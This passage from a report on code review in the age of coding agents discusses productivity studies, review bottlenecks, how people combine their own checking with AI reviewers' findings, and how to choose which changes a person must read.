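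Reviewers may also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial in spring 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. They accepted less than 44% of the generated code unchanged and spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting it, according to *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* (2025). Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is still a reason to test an AI reviewer with planted faults rather than rely on its users' opinions.

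### Review capacity at companies with coding agents

Agents produce more code than reviewers can comfortably handle. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 300 million work events from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* reports that they identified when each company began using AI tools, then compared changes at adopters with changes at other companies over the same period.

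After companies introduced agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests but did not complete significantly more features. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Most of that is presumably waiting time, because few people spend a week reading one change. But longer queues can't be the whole explanation, because the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled and comments per request rose by 35%. Either the code needed more correction or reviewers trusted it less.

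AI reviewers had not taken over much of this work. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, but AI agents wrote only 23.3% of the review comments. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI-generated code improves enough to need less manual review.

A preliminary version of the study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, had more positive results. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, reported that pull requests were going through faster. The later version may differ because it looks separately at agents that submit whole changes and assistants that complete a person's code.

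*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

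| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the load read everything as carefully as before, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

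Less human review did not visibly damage the code. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost human review had found little, or the AI reviewers replaced it adequately. There may also be damage that these measures miss, such as outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

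People report more human review than these records show. In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests that agents had opened in more established GitHub projects and that were merged in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer on 44.3% of them. That sample is small, and the person who ran the agent may have read the code without leaving a review.

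In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The figure doesn't distinguish between an agent checking its work in the same conversation and a new session with the same product, which can give quite different results. CodeRabbit also benefits if companies worry about this, so the figure is best taken as a sign that the practice is common. The survey also found that 45% saw review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

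Economists describe such bottlenecks with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low. As an illustration, take a standard production formula with this elasticity in which AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight:

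output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and no increase in AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are invented, and human effort includes much besides review. But the example shows how a company can generate far more code while releasing only a little more software.

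### Whether AI findings help people find more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), is the historical starting point for combined review by people and models. A model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. In that experiment, people mainly helped by removing false alarms. The models are now old, so this may have changed.

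Scientific papers offer newer evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. The study also measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper:

| Pair | Same criticism |
|---|---|
| Two people | 3.4% |
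| A person and an AI reviewer | 5.1% |
| Two AI reviewers | 20.9% |

An AI reviewer adds almost as many new points to one person's review as a second person would. A second AI reviewer repeats more of the first AI reviewer's points, which fits the finding that models' errors are highly correlated. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. Replacing the panel with AI reviewers would lose many of the other criticisms, though some of these may be matters of taste, because even two human experts rarely raise the same point.

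The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried AI reviews alongside human ones in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the AI reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Authors were almost evenly divided on whether the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews had missed. These are opinions, some from people whose own papers were under review, so they don't show how many real faults either kind of reviewer found.

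None of these studies measures whether people search less carefully once they have an AI reviewer's list. A little arithmetic shows when that would matter. Suppose a person working alone finds a share h of the faults, and an AI reviewer finds a share d. Someone who has read the AI's list accepts its real findings and then finds a share r of the faults it missed. Together they find

d + (1 − d)·r

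Suppose a person working alone finds h = 50% of the problems, and a reviewer that gives them a list finds d = 23%, the detection rate of the best reviewer in Cuadron and Gupta's study. If the person searches for the remaining problems as well as before, the pair finds 61.5% of the total. If the list makes the person careless and the share of remaining problems they find, r, falls to 20%, the pair finds only 38.4%. The pair finds fewer problems than the person alone whenever r is below (h − d)/(1 − d), which is about 35% here.

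If the AI reviewer finds at least as many faults as the person would alone, the pair will too, despite this kind of carelessness. The danger is greatest when people trust a weak AI reviewer, particularly one that reports "no problems found". The calculation leaves out false alarms and assumes that the person can tell when the AI's findings are correct.

### Reading before or after the AI reviewer's report

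The simplest protection is for people to write down their own findings before they open the AI reviewer's report, so that its list can't influence their search. The team can also use the overlap between the two lists to make a rough estimate of the minimum number of faults that nobody found. The drawback is that this takes more time, since the person has to read everything and may spend an hour finding a bug that the AI reviewer had already demonstrated with a failing test.

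Reading the report first saves the human reviewer that time and can direct them to parts of the code that need expert knowledge. But a long list of small points can use up their attention, and a false finding that is stated confidently may be hard to dismiss. An empty report may be worse, because it gives them a reason to stop looking for problems.

A quicker compromise starts before the person opens the AI's report. They read the task, look at which parts of the system have changed, and write down two or three things that would make the result unacceptable. For the price cache, these might be a customer seeing another customer's price and an old price remaining after a price change. The person then reads the report and checks any of these points that it doesn't cover. This takes a few minutes and lets the person decide what matters, which is where the experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues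 added most.

It isn't clear whether people find more faults in agents' work when they read the AI report before or after doing their own review. In the AAAI survey, 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Those who said it had not may have judged independently or ignored useful criticism, and people may not notice what has influenced them. A team can test this by planting faults in changes and showing reviewers the AI report first for a random half of the changes and afterwards for the other half. Reliably detecting the difference between finding 60% and 75% of the faults would take about 150 faults in each half, so a small team would need several months of data.

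### Choosing what a person must see

When people can't read everything, the team has to choose which changes they read. Otherwise reviewers choose for themselves by skimming, and 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer examination.

UT Austin's rule for when a second agent is worthwhile also works for people, if the team counts only the faults that remain after the tests and the AI review. Dividing the expected benefit by the time the review takes gives a ranking. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the person finds half of the remaining faults:

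| Change | Chance of a remaining fault | Harm, in hours of work | Review time | Hours saved per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for charging customers | 5% | 400 | 1 hour | 10 |
| New page in an internal report | 10% | 5 | 30 minutes | 0.5 |
| Wording of a help text | 2% | 1 | 6 minutes | 0.1 |

The report page is twice as likely to be wrong as the charging rule, but reviewing it takes more time than it saves. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, and for most teams a few fixed categories are enough. Gill's list is a sensible start. He would send changes to payments, access rights, database structures and interfaces shared with other programs to an engineer who owns that part of the system, regardless of who wrote them. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk, low-impact changes ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for human review must have a person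 review their work until their record improves.

Other signs can send a change to a person even if it falls outside these categories:

- The AI reviewers disagree, or the author agent has rejected a serious finding.
- The task allows more than one reasonable interpretation.
- The change goes beyond what the task asked for.
- The change is too large for the AI reviewer to handle well.

The harness, not the author agent, should apply these rules, using the changed files and the saved findings.

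An agent's past record may also be useful. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that the odds of a later reversal ranged from 0.50 to 1.31 times the same baseline. However, people may give different agents different kinds of work, so a team's own records are a better guide than a general ranking.

People should also review a random sample of the remaining changes. Otherwise, the team can't learn whether the changes it classes as low-risk really are. If people carefully read 60 randomly chosen changes and find no serious fault, the share of remaining changes with a serious fault they would have noticed is probably below 5%. If they notice only half of all serious faults, the share with any serious fault could be close to 10%. He and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people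 no longer read.

Even a good selection may leave more work than people can do. *The final bottleneck* describes one option, which is to limit how much enters the queue. For example, the open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers have no reason to trust. A company can limit the number of open changes per reviewer and have its agents wait when they reach that limit. This loses some of the agents' speed, but delaying a high-risk change is usually better than having a tired reviewer approve it without reading it.
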